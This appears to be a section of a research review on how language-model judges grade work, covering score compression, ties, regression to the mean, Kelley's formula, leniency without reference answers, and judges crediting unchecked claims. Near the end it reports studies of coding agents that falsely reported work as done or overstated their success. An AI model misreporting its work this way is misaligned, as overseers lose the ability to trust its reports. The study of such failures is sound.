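Corsi and colleagues also report that a model's error, its score J minus the human mark Q, correlated with Q at about −0.8. This mostly follows from the low slope, so it adds little separate evidence of compression. If J barely changes, J − Q must fall as Q rises. A judge that gave every assignment a 60 would have a correlation of exactly −1.

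Compression could explain why the models matched the human degree class for 63% of assignments at Cambridge, 53% at Nottingham and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan. According to the University of Cambridge's account, the researchers suspected that the difference was due to the range of marks, which was narrowest at Cambridge. A compressed judge is accurate near its crossover point, so it does well when most marks are close to that point.

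The models' average absolute error was 3.1 points larger at Manchester Metropolitan than at Cambridge, and the paper finds that the different mix of marks accounted for only 0.4 points of that gap. Among assignments that humans had marked in the 60s, the average error was still 5.4 points at Manchester Metropolitan, compared with 2.4 at Cambridge. The rest of the gap came from something about the assignments, the writing or the human marking, but the study can't show which.

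### Tied scores

When judges must give whole-number scores on a short scale, bunching produces ties. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) gave 12 judges 5,000 prompts, each with a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer. The judges scored each answer separately, without a reference answer. The chosen answers often averaged above 8 out of 10, but for some judges, including Qwen2.5 70B, the rejected ones still averaged between 7 and 8.

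The researchers then counted how often the judges agreed with GPT-4's preference. Strict agreement requires the preferred answer to get the higher score, while lenient agreement also accepts a tie, so the difference between the two is the share of ties. On the five-point scale, Llama 70B had a strict agreement of 50.1% and a lenient agreement of 92.6%, which means that it gave both answers the same score in 42.5% of pairs. The remaining 7.4% were in the wrong order. The same subtraction for three judges on both scales gives:

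| Judge and scale | Preferred answer higher | Tie | Preferred answer lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B, 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5 70B, 1 to 5 | 35.7% | 51.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5 70B, 1 to 10 | 38.9% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

The longer scale produced fewer ties for all three judges, but this isn't always an improvement. Llama put 11 percentage points more pairs in the right order and 4 points more in the wrong order, so it could tell apart some of the answers it had scored equally on the shorter scale. InternLM put 17 points more in the right order and 18 points more in the wrong order, which is no better than breaking the ties at random.

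The high scores for rejected answers are limited evidence of compression, because an answer can lose to a better one and still be good. GPT-4 also had to prefer one answer even when the two were about equally good, and in those cases a tie may be the right result. The scores are also near the top of the scale, so part of the bunching may occur because a lenient judge has little room left to score better answers higher.

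But at least some of the ties are probably harmful. The judge in the best-of-N study could usually pick the better of two tied answers when it compared them directly, so its scores had lost differences it could detect. Small gaps between scores also make a ranking more sensitive to noise. Girrbach and colleagues had each judge score every answer ten times at a temperature that allows some randomness, and even the most consistent judges gave their most common score for an answer only 70% to 80% of the time.

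### When compression is only apparent

Errors in the human marks make a judge look more compressed than it is, an effect called regression to the mean. Suppose 100 essays all deserve a 5, but a human marker gives half of them a 4 and half a 6 by chance. A perfect judge would give them all a 5, so it would seem a point too generous to the essays marked 4 and a point too harsh on those marked 6.

If the errors are random and two equally good markers correlate at 0.6, a judge with a true slope b of 1 has a measured slope of only 0.6 against either marker. Any other true slope shrinks in the same proportion.

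Corsi and colleagues had only one official mark per assignment, and they acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the markers' errors from the models'. They cite an earlier study of psychology marking, in which pairs of markers correlated at between 0.47 and 0.93 on compulsory units and less closely on optional ones. If the correlation for their own assignments were 0.47, the observed slopes of 0.25 to 0.30 would correspond to true slopes of 0.53 to 0.64. At 0.93, the true slopes would be 0.27 to 0.32. Human error may therefore explain a good part of the compression in the UK study. To explain all of it, the markers would have to correlate at only 0.25 to 0.30. That is below the range for compulsory units, but agreement was weaker on optional units, so it can't be ruled out. The three models tended to make the same errors, but this doesn't settle whether the markers or the models were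 wrong, because one wrong human mark makes all three models look wrong in the same direction.

Two raters scored each of the English learners' essays, so their disagreement is known. A line predicting one rater's level from the other's had a slope of 0.50. The reference was the average of the two ratings, which contains less error than either one, so a judge that didn't compress its scores should have a slope of about 0.67 against it. The judges' slopes were well below that, at 0.29 to 0.44, which corresponds to true slopes of roughly 0.4 to 0.7.

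*LLM Judges as Raters* used the two independent markers of its English essays more directly, sorting each of the four sets by the first marker's scores and measuring the judges' errors against the second's. In the example of the 100 essays, a second marker who also errs by chance averages 5 on both halves, so the perfect judge's apparent error disappears. A judge that really compresses scores will still be more generous to the weak half than to the strong half.

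The result depended on the essays:

- On set 1, all 11 judges compressed. The median slope of their error against quality was −0.72 points, on a scale with a range of 5.
- On set 7, all 11 compressed again, with a median slope of −3.28 on a range of 12.
- On set 2, there was no compression.
- On set 8, which consists of long narratives, the pattern reversed. The median slope was +2.04 on a range of 25, so the judges exaggerated the difference between weak and strong essays.

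As a control, the audit repeated the calculation with the first marker in place of the judge. The control's slope was positive on the two sets where the judges compressed scores, so the method did not cause the compression. The same judges did not compress scores on the other two sets, so compression depends on the task as well as the judge.

Errors at the ends of a scale can also give a false impression of leniency or harshness. A judge cannot score below the minimum or above the maximum, so any error on the worst work is too generous and any error on the best work is too harsh. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) tested judges on the clock-drawing test, in which doctors look for signs of cognitive impairment in a patient's drawing of a clock. The 597 drawings had human scores from 0 to 5, with about 100 at each score. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings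 that humans had scored 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that humans had scored 5.

The researchers had trained an image classifier on other drawings from the same source. It faced the same limits at both ends of the scale, so it shows roughly how much of this compression is unavoidable. The classifier made errors towards the middle on 25.6% of the drawings, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5, and GPT-5's slope was only 0.05 lower. GPT-5 therefore compressed its scores a little more than the classifier did, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet compressed theirs more than GPT-5.

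GPT-5 also gave the top score to 26 of the drawings worth 4 and to only 22 of those worth 5. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model can give extreme scores but tends not to when the work deserves them. At the top of the scale, the results could equally mean that GPT-5 can't tell a 4 from a 5, because it gave a 5 to about a quarter of each group. The results at the bottom support their conclusion better, because GPT-5 gave a 0 to about a third of the drawings worth 0 and to only two of those worth 1.

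### Possible causes

Girrbach and colleagues suggest that most answers seem strong when a judge scores them one at a time. Direct comparisons succeed in separating tied answers, which supports this explanation.

However, giving a judge more to compare with doesn't reliably widen its scores. When the physics judges marked three solutions together, their marks became more alike. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* attributes this to the first solution setting the standard for the other two. In the UK study, the chosen prompts included the usual share of assignments in each grade band, and the models still compressed their scores. Zhang and colleagues added 30 scored drawings to the prompt, five for each score. The share of drawings worth 5 that GPT-5 scored correctly then rose from 22% to 52%, but the share for drawings worth 0 rose only from 35% to 41%. A lack of comparisons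 seems to be part of the cause of compression, more so at the top of that scale than at the bottom.

Some ties come from how programs read the score. Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible one, and at temperature zero the program keeps only the most probable. Suppose the probabilities for Pantry are 30% for a 5, 60% for a 6 and 10% for a 7, while those for a rival project are 10%, 60% and 30%. Both projects get a 6, even though their averages are 5.8 and 6.2. *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies this loss of information as a main source of inconsistency between a judge's scores and its comparisons.

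*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) measured how much information is lost by using only a judge's most probable score. With this method, GPT-4o gave both answers the same score in 8% to 22% of pairs, and a Llama model did so in 14% to 45%, depending on the setting. On the tied pairs, the average score, weighted by probability, favoured the better answer 61% to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The ties therefore hid some information about which answer was better, but not a great deal.

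This explains ties much better than it explains a low slope. Taking the average instead can pull extreme scores closer to the middle of the scale. If a judge's most probable score is 10, the maximum, any remaining probability falls on lower scores and brings the average below 10. A small loss of detail could also hardly produce errors of nearly 12 points on first-class assignments.

A more plausible explanation for those errors is that the judges respond to the wrong features, such as complex sentences, which OpRaise found they reward. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of the writing, such as vocabulary and sentence length. Together with the university, these explained 38.5% of the variation in the models' combined marks but only 11.1% of the variation in the human marks. Combining the models exaggerates the contrast, but the figure for each model alone was still between 32% and 37%.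 If weak and strong assignments are about equally fluent, a judge that rewards fluency will give them similar marks. The study shows a correlation, though, and doesn't test whether rewarding fluency causes the compression.

The judge and the human raters may also be using different standards. The top level of the rubric for English learners described "native-like facility". Rao and Callison-Burch think the raters learned in training to judge the students against other learners, while a language model that has only the rubric may take the phrase literally and withhold the highest scores. They add that the pattern of errors also fits other causes, and they did not test different wordings of the rubric.

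Scoring near the average may be reasonable when a judge is uncertain, because it risks a smaller error. That could be sensible for a submission as thin as Pantry, but it is harder to defend for a full-length essay.

The last possible cause is alignment, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. It usually combines instruction tuning, on examples of how to carry out requests, with preference tuning, on judgments about which replies are better. Zhang and colleagues suggest that human raters avoid extreme scores and that preference tuning passes this habit on to the model. They did not test this idea, but they did test whether medical caution was the cause by removing the medical language from the prompt. The problem got worse, and GPT-5 then recognised only 5% of the best drawings.

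*Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (Sato, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after alignment, which the studies of leniency did not do. Both versions of four small open models (Gemma, Mistral, Llama 3 and Qwen2) scored translations, grammar corrections and the difficulty of words from 0 to 9. After alignment, the translation scores for most language pairs clustered around 8. The distribution of human scores differed quite a bit between language pairs, but the distribution of the aligned models' scores was much the same for each pair.

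The researchers measured the clustering with kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve and high when most scores sit close to one value with a few far away. On English-to-German translations, kurtosis rose from 0.3 to 128 for Gemma, from 0.4 to 53 for Mistral and from 2.5 to 21 for Llama. The human scores had a kurtosis of 1.5.

This is good evidence that alignment can concentrate a judge's scores, but it does not always do so. Scores for translations from Nepali or Sinhala did not cluster this way. On Romanian-to-English translations, Llama's scores became less concentrated after alignment, and their correlation with the human scores rose from 0.57 to 0.77. Across all the translation tests, the aligned version had the higher correlation in 24 of 28 cases. The four exceptions all involved Gemma, the model with the strongest clustering.

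The raw models' wider spread doesn't necessarily mean they grade better, either. Sato and colleagues note that these models follow instructions poorly, so some of their scores may have been close to random. Kurtosis also differs from b, because a judge can be right to cluster its scores when most of the translations are good. The study compares models only before and after the entire alignment process, so it can't show whether the clustering came from preference tuning, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, or from learning to follow instructions.

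## Grading work with little content or no clear standard

Pantry's three-sentence description makes it a thin submission, and seeing the code or a demonstration would help the judge. Another hackathon entry, Chorus, helps choirs rehearse online, and its team submitted the code, a video and the results of a trial with 40 singers. Chorus is hard to grade because the rubric includes a score for "impact" without a definition. It would score well if impact means how much a project helps each user, and badly if it means how many people would use it.

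Chorus is poorly specified because it has no clear standard to be graded against. A second video would not fix this, since only the organisers can decide what "impact" means. Many real submissions have both little content and no clear standard, which makes studies of them harder to interpret.

### What a good grader could do

A thin submission should get a low score if the submission itself is being graded. A student who hands in an 80-word essay has shown the examiner all of the work, and an undeveloped argument is a weakness in it. Pantry's score, however, is for the app, which the submission only describes. A 2 could be far too low for the app, but it would still be fair if the organisers had warned the teams that they would give credit only for what the description demonstrates.

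A middling score is more useful with a stated range, such as "5, but anything from 2 to 8 is possible". Without the range, readers can't tell it from a 5 for a project that the judge examined closely and found average.

The grader could also ask Pantry's team for more or decline to give a score. Asking is best when there is time, but the grader can't do it within a single grading call. If it declines, the organisers must decide how to count the missing score, and counting it as a fail can be a serious mistake. In tests of four graders on factual questions, *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* found that 79% to 89% of the answers marked "cannot judge" were correct. That verdict was also among the least likely to be repeated when the graders ran a second time.

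A low score for Chorus would penalise its team for the organisers' vagueness. A middling score is little better, since it hides that the right score depends on how the criterion is defined. The grader could instead give one score for each meaning, such as 8 for benefit per user and 3 for reach, or ask the organisers which one they intended.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of an OpenAI rubric for detecting political bias. The rubric relies on terms such as "objectivity" and "legitimate viewpoints", which different political traditions understand differently. In a borderline case, a language-model judge has to apply one meaning, and a score alone doesn't show which.

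### When a middling score is right

There is a good statistical argument for giving thin work a middling score. Weak evidence is mostly noise, so an extreme impression based on it is probably too extreme, and the judge should move its estimate towards the average. Kelley's formula, named after the psychologist Truman Kelley, gives the size of the adjustment:

estimate = r × observed + (1 − r) × group mean

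The observed score is the score the evidence suggests at face value. The reliability, r, is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from real differences in quality. The judge should give the observed score if r is 1 and the group mean if r is 0.

Suppose Pantry's description looks like a 2 and the reliability of such short descriptions is only 0.2. The estimate of Pantry's worth then depends on which group's average is used. If the average project in the contest is worth 6, the estimate is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.2, a middling score. But Pantry also belongs to the smaller group of projects with very short descriptions. If those average 3, the estimate is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.8.

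The evidence is the same in both cases, and the 2.4-point difference comes entirely from the choice of group. The smaller group is the right one if the organisers know its average, because it takes into account that Pantry's team wrote very little. Teams may write little because they spent the last hour fixing bugs, or because they have nothing to describe. The organisers could find out whether writing little is a bad sign by having the panel try a sample of these projects.

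The right average score for doubtful work can also be high. If 79% to 89% of answers marked "cannot judge" are correct, the best estimate for such an answer is around 0.8 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a cautious 0.5 would be much too harsh.

A judge should report a range with even a good estimate, because the number alone doesn't show how precise it is. If the quality of the projects in the group has a standard deviation of 2 points, the error in the estimate has a standard deviation of 2 × √(1 − r), which is 1.8 points when r is 0.2 and 0.9 points when r is 0.8. A 2.8 for Pantry therefore means a range of about 1 to 4.6 within one standard deviation, while a 2.8 for a well-documented project is about twice as precise.

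Giving each thin entry the best estimate of its quality can also be a bad rule for a contest. If every team with a three-sentence description gets about a 5, a team whose project deserves a 3 can score higher by writing less. As more weak teams do this, the average quality of thin entries falls and a 5 becomes too high. Organisers may therefore prefer to give low scores when evidence is missing, even when a low score is not the best guess about the project.

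### Telling caution from a fault

A judge that follows Kelley's formula perfectly will give compressed scores, which is a sensible response to poor evidence. If the evidence equals the true quality plus noise, the judge's scores rise by only r points for each point of quality, so b in the straight-line model equals r.

A better test of such a judge is to check what the panel gives, on average, for each score the judge gives. Projects that the judge scores 5 should average 5 from the panel, and each one-point increase in the judge's score should come with an average increase of one point in the panel's, which is a slope of 1. This slope equals the correlation between the two sets of scores multiplied by the panel's standard deviation and divided by the judge's. Random errors in the panel's scores distort b but not this slope.

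The UK university study gives a rough example. For Gemini at Cambridge, dividing the correlation of 0.58 by the relative spread of 0.46 gives a slope of about 1.3, so Gemini bunched its marks somewhat more than its uncertainty justified. For Claude at Nottingham, the slope is about 0.55 (0.46 ÷ 0.83), so Claude's marks should have been closer together, given how poorly they matched the human ones.

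### A judge that gets the adjustment right

Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, tested GPT-5-mini on a task where the right adjustment is known. Online workers had typed out the text in 100 hard-to-read images, spread over ten pages. The judge had to estimate a worker's score over all ten pages from the number of images the worker got right on one randomly chosen page. The prompt also gave the average for all workers, 42.5 out of 100, and the standard deviation.

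The line fitted to the judge's ratings was

rating = 20.2 + 0.525 × percentage correct on the page

With r = 0.525 and a group mean of 42.5, Kelley's formula gives an intercept of 0.475 × 42.5, which is also 20.2. A worker with three correct answers out of ten got about 36 instead of 30. The line was very close to the best prediction of the workers' true scores from a single page, so the judge adjusted by about the right amount.

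Human raters with the same information as the judge gave ratings that followed a line with a similar slope, 0.57, but the line explained only 27% of the variation in their ratings, compared with 99% for the judge. The humans also rated work nearly 10 points higher when they knew that the rating would determine the worker's bonus. Telling the judge about the bonus did not change its ratings. The judge's average error was 9 points smaller than the humans' without the bonus and 13 points smaller with it.

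So a language model can handle thin evidence well if the prompt supplies the right average. But a good middling score also needs a range, and the judge gave none because the researchers asked only for a number.

### Chief executives in the bottom fifth

The same model did much worse without those numbers. Rilke and Sliwka asked it to rate the 2024 performance of the chief executives of the large American companies in the S&P 500. The prompt contained only the names of the executive and the company, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in training.

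One five-point scale used phrases, from "Unsatisfactory" to "Outstanding". The other defined each class as a fifth of the S&P 500's chief executives, so that a 1 meant the worst 20%. The researchers used equivalent scales for the online workers:

| Who the judge rated | Scale | Lowest class | Middle class | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | Phrases | 0.0% | 60.6% | 3.41 |
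| Chief executives | Fifths | 0.2% | 49.3% | 3.57 |
| Workers | Phrases | 7.7% | 56.5% | 3.02 |
| Workers | Fifths | 22.3% | 15.8% | 3.05 |

On the scale of fifths, each class should by definition contain 20% of the executives, so the average should be 3. The judge put 0.2% in the lowest class, one person instead of about 100. Its average was 3.57, so it was lenient by 0.57 points. This calculation needs no human scores.

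Caution could explain some of this, because a judge that knows little about an executive should guess near the middle. But caution would leave the top classes as empty as the bottom ones, and the judge put 47% of the executives in the top two classes and less than 4% in the bottom two. In terms of Kelley's formula, it moved its estimates towards an average that was too high.

Rilke and Sliwka suggest that the model learned this from writing about business leaders, which tends to avoid harsh judgments, but they did not test the idea. Human managers show much the same pattern when they rate employees. In ten published sets of company ratings that the paper reproduces, the lowest category never contains more than 2% of staff.

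The results for the workers show the effect of a missing standard more clearly. The judge had the same evidence on both scales. When the classes were phrases, with no definition of how far above average a worker must be to "exceed expectations", it put 56.5% of the workers in the middle class. When the classes were fifths, it spread them almost evenly. The vague standard led to bunching, but the judge was hardly lenient on either scale.

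For the executives, defining the classes helped much less. A definition may not help much when the judge has no evidence to apply it to. The comparison is not a clean test of this, because the workers' prompt also included the overall average, and a typing task differs from running a company in many other ways.

A third study falls between the two. GPT-5-mini wrote 200-word job applications at five levels of quality, and a separate instance rated them without knowing the levels. When it rated them one at a time using the phrases, most from the lowest level got a 2 or a 3. When it rated five at once using fifths, it correctly put about 20% in each class. For the executives, rating five at once raised the share in the lowest class only to 0.8%, and the average rating went up.

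This suggests that comparison works better when the judge can see what it is comparing. The leniency towards weak applications is less certain, because the quality levels were instructions to the writing model rather than human ratings. If the writing model failed to produce a very bad application when told to, a score of 2 or 3 may have been fair.

### Short essays

*LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) reports that language-model judges overrate short or underdeveloped essays. Six GPT and Llama models, from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Scout, scored 5,269 essays by school students and English learners. Each model was given the task, the rubric and the essay.

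The researchers then read the essays on which judges and humans disagreed most. Many of those with low human scores were easy to read but short, with barely supported claims. The judges often scored them slightly higher than the humans did, and noted in their feedback that the essay addressed the question even if the argument was weak. Essays with higher human scores were clearly longer but about equally readable. A judge that gives too much credit for readable, relevant prose would therefore score the short, poorly supported essays too high.

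The judge has the whole essay, so a lack of evidence doesn't justify this generosity. Moving the score towards the average would make sense only if the judge were estimating how well the student writes in general.

The evidence for this finding is fairly weak, though. It comes from reading individual cases, and the paper doesn't give the judges' errors for short and long essays of equal quality. More broadly, the paper finds that judges score weak essays too high and strong ones too low, but regression to the mean exaggerates this pattern because the paper uses one human rater's scores both to sort the essays and to measure the judges' errors.

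The pattern also varied between sets of essays. On one set of 1,569 essays, most models scored slightly below the humans at most levels. On another, Llama 3, Llama 4, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 gave the weakest essays scores close to the human ones, while GPT-5 mini was more generous. Kundu and Barbosa had earlier found ChatGPT stricter than the human raters on the same collection of school essays (*Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?*, 2024).

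The human graders may also contribute to the gap. If they reward length for its own sake, a judge that doesn't will look generous to short essays. In the UK university study, the models rewarded length instead. How judges compare with humans on short essays therefore depends partly on which humans provide the reference grades.

### Almost empty project descriptions

The study closest to Pantry's situation is *How Do Hackathons Foster Creativity?*, in which four small open models rated 21,318 real hackathon descriptions for novelty and usefulness on a five-point scale. Gemma 2 gave a 3 to about 80% of them for novelty and about 75% for usefulness. Mistral and Llama 3.1 gave a 4 to roughly 65%. Prometheus, a model trained specifically for grading, spread its scores more evenly from 2 to 5.

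One of the descriptions was almost empty. Llama's assessment mentioned the lack of a clear and unique concept, but also described the project as a feasible solution to a practical problem, with "some originality in its approach". Two people who had judged hackathons reviewed the models' assessments and found them often too optimistic and too similar. They also found that the assessments sometimes described projects as having functions nobody had shown to exist, which can also happen with long descriptions.

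Gemma usually gave 3 to descriptions of this kind, while Mistral and Llama usually gave 4. This difference makes it harder to explain Gemma's 3s as cautious middling scores of the kind Kelley's formula produces. If the models were estimating the quality of a typical project, their usual scores should be close together, but they were a full point apart on a five-point scale. At least one of the models was therefore leaning towards the wrong value.

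The study can't show whether thin descriptions caused the bunching, because the researchers did not separate short descriptions from long ones. Gemma may have given a 3 to detailed descriptions just as often. Only 30 projects had human ratings, too few to show which model's usual score was closest to the right average. These models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026 have.

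### Answers that are partly right

Short factual answers make it easier to see how a judge grades incomplete work, because the complete answer is known. In *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), language models graded answers to 400 trivia questions as correct or incorrect, with reference answers in the prompt. Human graders agreed with one another on more than 98% of the answers, so the standard was clear.

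One question asked for five Tudor monarchs. A typical wrong answer included James I, and an incomplete one read "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth", without the numbers that identify the last three. The best judges caught nearly all answers of the first kind and missed most of the second:

| Fault in the answer | GPT-4 Turbo rejected | Llama 3 70B rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Names a wrong person or thing | 98% | 97% |
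| Gives only part of the answer | 34% | 23% |

Thakur and colleagues conclude that judges tend to "judge positively when in doubt", and they estimate the size of the effect with a simple model. A judge gives the right verdict with probability P_c. In the remaining cases it says "correct" with probability P₊. The two rates follow from this:

true positive rate = P_c + (1 − P_c) × P₊

true negative rate = P_c + (1 − P_c) × (1 − P₊)

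| Judge | P_c | P₊ | True positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 96% | 91% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 99% | 88% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | almost 100% | 66% |
| JudgeLM 7B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 74% | 94% |

This is the straight-line model again, with b equal to P_c and the crossover point equal to P₊. It also has the same form as Kelley's formula, with P₊ in place of the group mean. Llama 2 behaves as if 99% of the answers it can't grade were correct, and JudgeLM as if 19% were. Each rate would be reasonable only if that share of those answers were correct. The model estimates these rates from the judges' error rates and doesn't measure doubt directly.

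A judge with a P₊ above 0.5 isn't necessarily lenient overall. GPT-4 Turbo accepts too many answers when fewer than 69% are correct, and too few when more are. Thakur and colleagues found that the judges closest to the human graders tended to reject correct answers more often than they accepted wrong ones, which can happen when most of the answers are correct.

These are old models, and they had to reply with a single word. The more recent judge in *Beyond Case Law*, by contrast, was stricter than the humans on underspecified answers. Both the judge and the humans, two of the paper's authors, had an official reference answer, and the humans agreed closely with each other. The humans in the two studies seem to have applied different standards, because the trivia graders counted incomplete answers as wrong. A judge's apparent leniency or severity towards incomplete answers therefore depends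 partly on how complete the human graders expect an answer to be.

### When the judge doesn't know the answer

A question can have a clear standard, such as a reference answer, that the judge isn't given. The judge must then work out the answer itself, and if it makes the same mistake as the submission, the wrong answer will appear correct.

Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested language-model judges with and without reference answers in three languages. Without a reference answer, the judges accepted too many wrong answers. Adding a reference answer changed up to 85% of their verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally brought the verdicts closer to a sample of human judgments. The 85% is a maximum, so it doesn't show how large the effect usually is.

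Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested more directly whether the judge's own knowledge matters. They collected 1,200 answers to questions in mathematics, reasoning and finance, and people with finance degrees labelled them correct or incorrect. Five of the models that had written the answers also served as judges, so the researchers knew which questions each judge could answer itself. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

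| Judge | Could answer, no reference | Could not answer, no reference | Could not answer, human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.59 |

Four of the five judges agreed with the humans much less on questions the judges couldn't answer themselves. Yi, the fifth judge, graded poorly whether or not it could answer the question. A judge's overall agreement with the humans can hide this problem if the judge can answer most of the questions.

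Hard questions may also be harder to grade for other reasons, but the last column suggests that these matter less. With a human-written reference answer, GPT-4o and Llama agreed with the humans about as well on questions they couldn't answer as on those they could. When a judge wrote its own reference answer, the gap remained. When GPT-4o compared pairs of answers using its own reference, kappa was 0.78 for questions it could answer and 0.14 for the rest.

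A low kappa shows disagreement but not its direction, so these figures don't measure leniency. Krumdick and colleagues also looked at the types of error and found that, on average, judges accepted wrong answers more often when they had written them. The gap was especially large when the judges had no reference or only one they had written. This fits the idea that a judge misses mistakes it would make itself. Judges given a deliberately wrong reference rejected many correct answers.

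An incomplete reference has a similar effect. In the study that counted "cannot judge" verdicts, a judge that had only a list of reference answers graded 624 answers. It accepted 5 wrong answers and rejected 66 right ones.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested a judge on 500 pairs with and without a reference answer. The reference raised the judge's balanced accuracy, the average of its true positive and true negative rates, from 0.645 to 0.919. It also raised b in the straight-line model from 0.29 to 0.84. Part of the gain was automatic, because a correct answer in this test repeated the reference.

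The study also tested summaries, where many different texts are acceptable. A judge given a reference summary tended to flag more error-free sentences, although the increase could have been due to chance under one of the two scoring methods. The paper concludes that a reference helps when it is the only acceptable answer and does harm when it is one of many. Hackathon projects also have many acceptable forms, so the organisers can't fix a vague rubric by showing the judge last year's winner as the correct answer.

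### When more than one score is defensible

For some submissions, the standard allows more than one score. Suppose six out of ten experts would call Chorus's impact high and four would call it low, all for good reasons. Validation of a judge usually treats the majority view as the correct label, so answering "low" for Chorus counts as the same error as answering "low" for a project that all ten experts called high.

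When work has more than one correct rating, common ways of validating judges can lead evaluators to choose the wrong judge. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compared these methods with one that allows for several correct ratings. The judge chosen by the common methods performed 34% worse than the one chosen by the new method.

Novelty seems to lack a clear standard. In the hackathon study, two experienced people rated the same 30 projects, and their agreement on novelty had a kappa of only 0.04 on the five-point scale. When the researchers merged the scores into two groups, 1 to 3 and 4 to 5, kappa rose to 0.18 for novelty and 0.53 for usefulness. One difficulty is that an idea that was new when the team built it may be common by the time somebody rates it. If the rubric doesn't say which date to judge novelty from, the rater has to choose one.

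The examiners gave the Thai bar answer 1, 7 and 8, while the model judges gave it 5.5 to 6. The examiner who gave it a 1 objected that the candidate had neither named the relevant section of the law nor explained its good-faith exception. The judges' written reasons, which Akarajaradwong and colleagues reproduce, help explain their middling scores. The judges also noted the missing section but considered the reasoning acceptable, and one wrote that the good-faith argument was there even though the candidate had not named the section.

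The examiners' average was 5.3, so by the usual measure the judges' 5.5 was almost exactly right. Yet no examiner gave a score between 1 and 7. A score of 5.5 misses the three examiners' scores by 2.8 points on average, compared with 2.3 for a score of 7. But 5.5 is the better guess if the council counts large errors much more heavily than small ones.

Kelley's formula doesn't help here, because the uncertainty is about how to score the answer, not what the candidate wrote. All six graders had the complete answer, but the grading regulation doesn't determine its score.

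## Accepting claims that nobody has checked

A judge is credulous if it gives credit for a claim about a submission as though it had checked the submission. For example, Pantry's team wrote, "The app works," and a credulous judge would treat that sentence as proof that the app works.

A team's statement that its app works is still some evidence that it does. Suppose half of the 200 apps in the contest work, and that 90% of teams with a working app claim that it works, as do 60% of teams with a broken one. That makes 90 true claims and 60 false ones, so an app whose team makes the claim has a 60% chance of working. A judge who reads the claim should therefore raise its estimate from 50% to 60%, but a credulous judge raises it close to 100%. Writing the claim also takes no effort, so if judges reward it, more teams with broken apps will make it, and it will become weaker evidence.

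A judge can give credit for an unchecked claim without being lenient overall. Suppose a harsh judge scores two points below the panel on average, and gives Pantry a 3 with the claim and a 1 without it. Adding two points to all its scores would correct the average, but teams that made the claim would still gain two points for it. Another judge might give Pantry a 6 with or without the claim, which is too generous, but not because of the claim. To tell the two faults apart, someone has to have the judge score the same app with and without the claim.

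A judge can also accept a false claim after checking it, for example if it reads Pantry's code but overlooks a bug. Such mistakes lower the true negative rate, just as accepting the team's false claims unchecked does, so a low rate alone doesn't show that the judge failed to check.

### What it would take to check Pantry

A judge with only the three-sentence description can answer just the first of these questions:

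| Question about Pantry | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| Does the idea fit the contest's theme? | The description |
| Did the team train the recognition model itself? | The code and the training files |
| Does the app work? | Running it on photos that the team did not choose |
| Is it ready to launch? | Running it, plus evidence on cost, security and heavy use |

Reading the code could refute the claim about the model, for example if the app sends every photo to another company's recognition service. But reading the code can't fully settle whether the app works, because code that looks right may fail when it runs.

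A passing test supports only claims about what it checks. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done". But it had put the changes in the wrong place, so they were missing from the code change it was supposed to update. Of the unfaithful claims in that study, 235 (69.3%) overstated how far the agent had succeeded. In 56 cases, the agent inferred a broader success from one completed step or a limited check.

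Some claims can be verified just by looking at the code. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) describes a mechanical check for the code changes behind ten fixes that software agents had announced. Four of the ten failed the check. Ten claims are too few to estimate a general rate, but they show that agents can be wrong even about fixes that are very easy to verify.

### Fourteen judges and 366 faulty programs

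*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known measurement of how often judges accept false statements. The study used 366 faulty Python programs that high-school students had written for 69 assignments. Fourteen language models each corrected the programs and wrote comments telling the students what to fix. Each model then judged the comments from all 14.

Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models. A comment was valid if it identified a real fault, suggested an improvement or added a harmless explanation. It was invalid if it was wrong or referred to code that the student's program did not contain. Of the 5,973 labelled comments, 453 (7.6%) were invalid: 362 were wrong and 91 referred to non-existent code.

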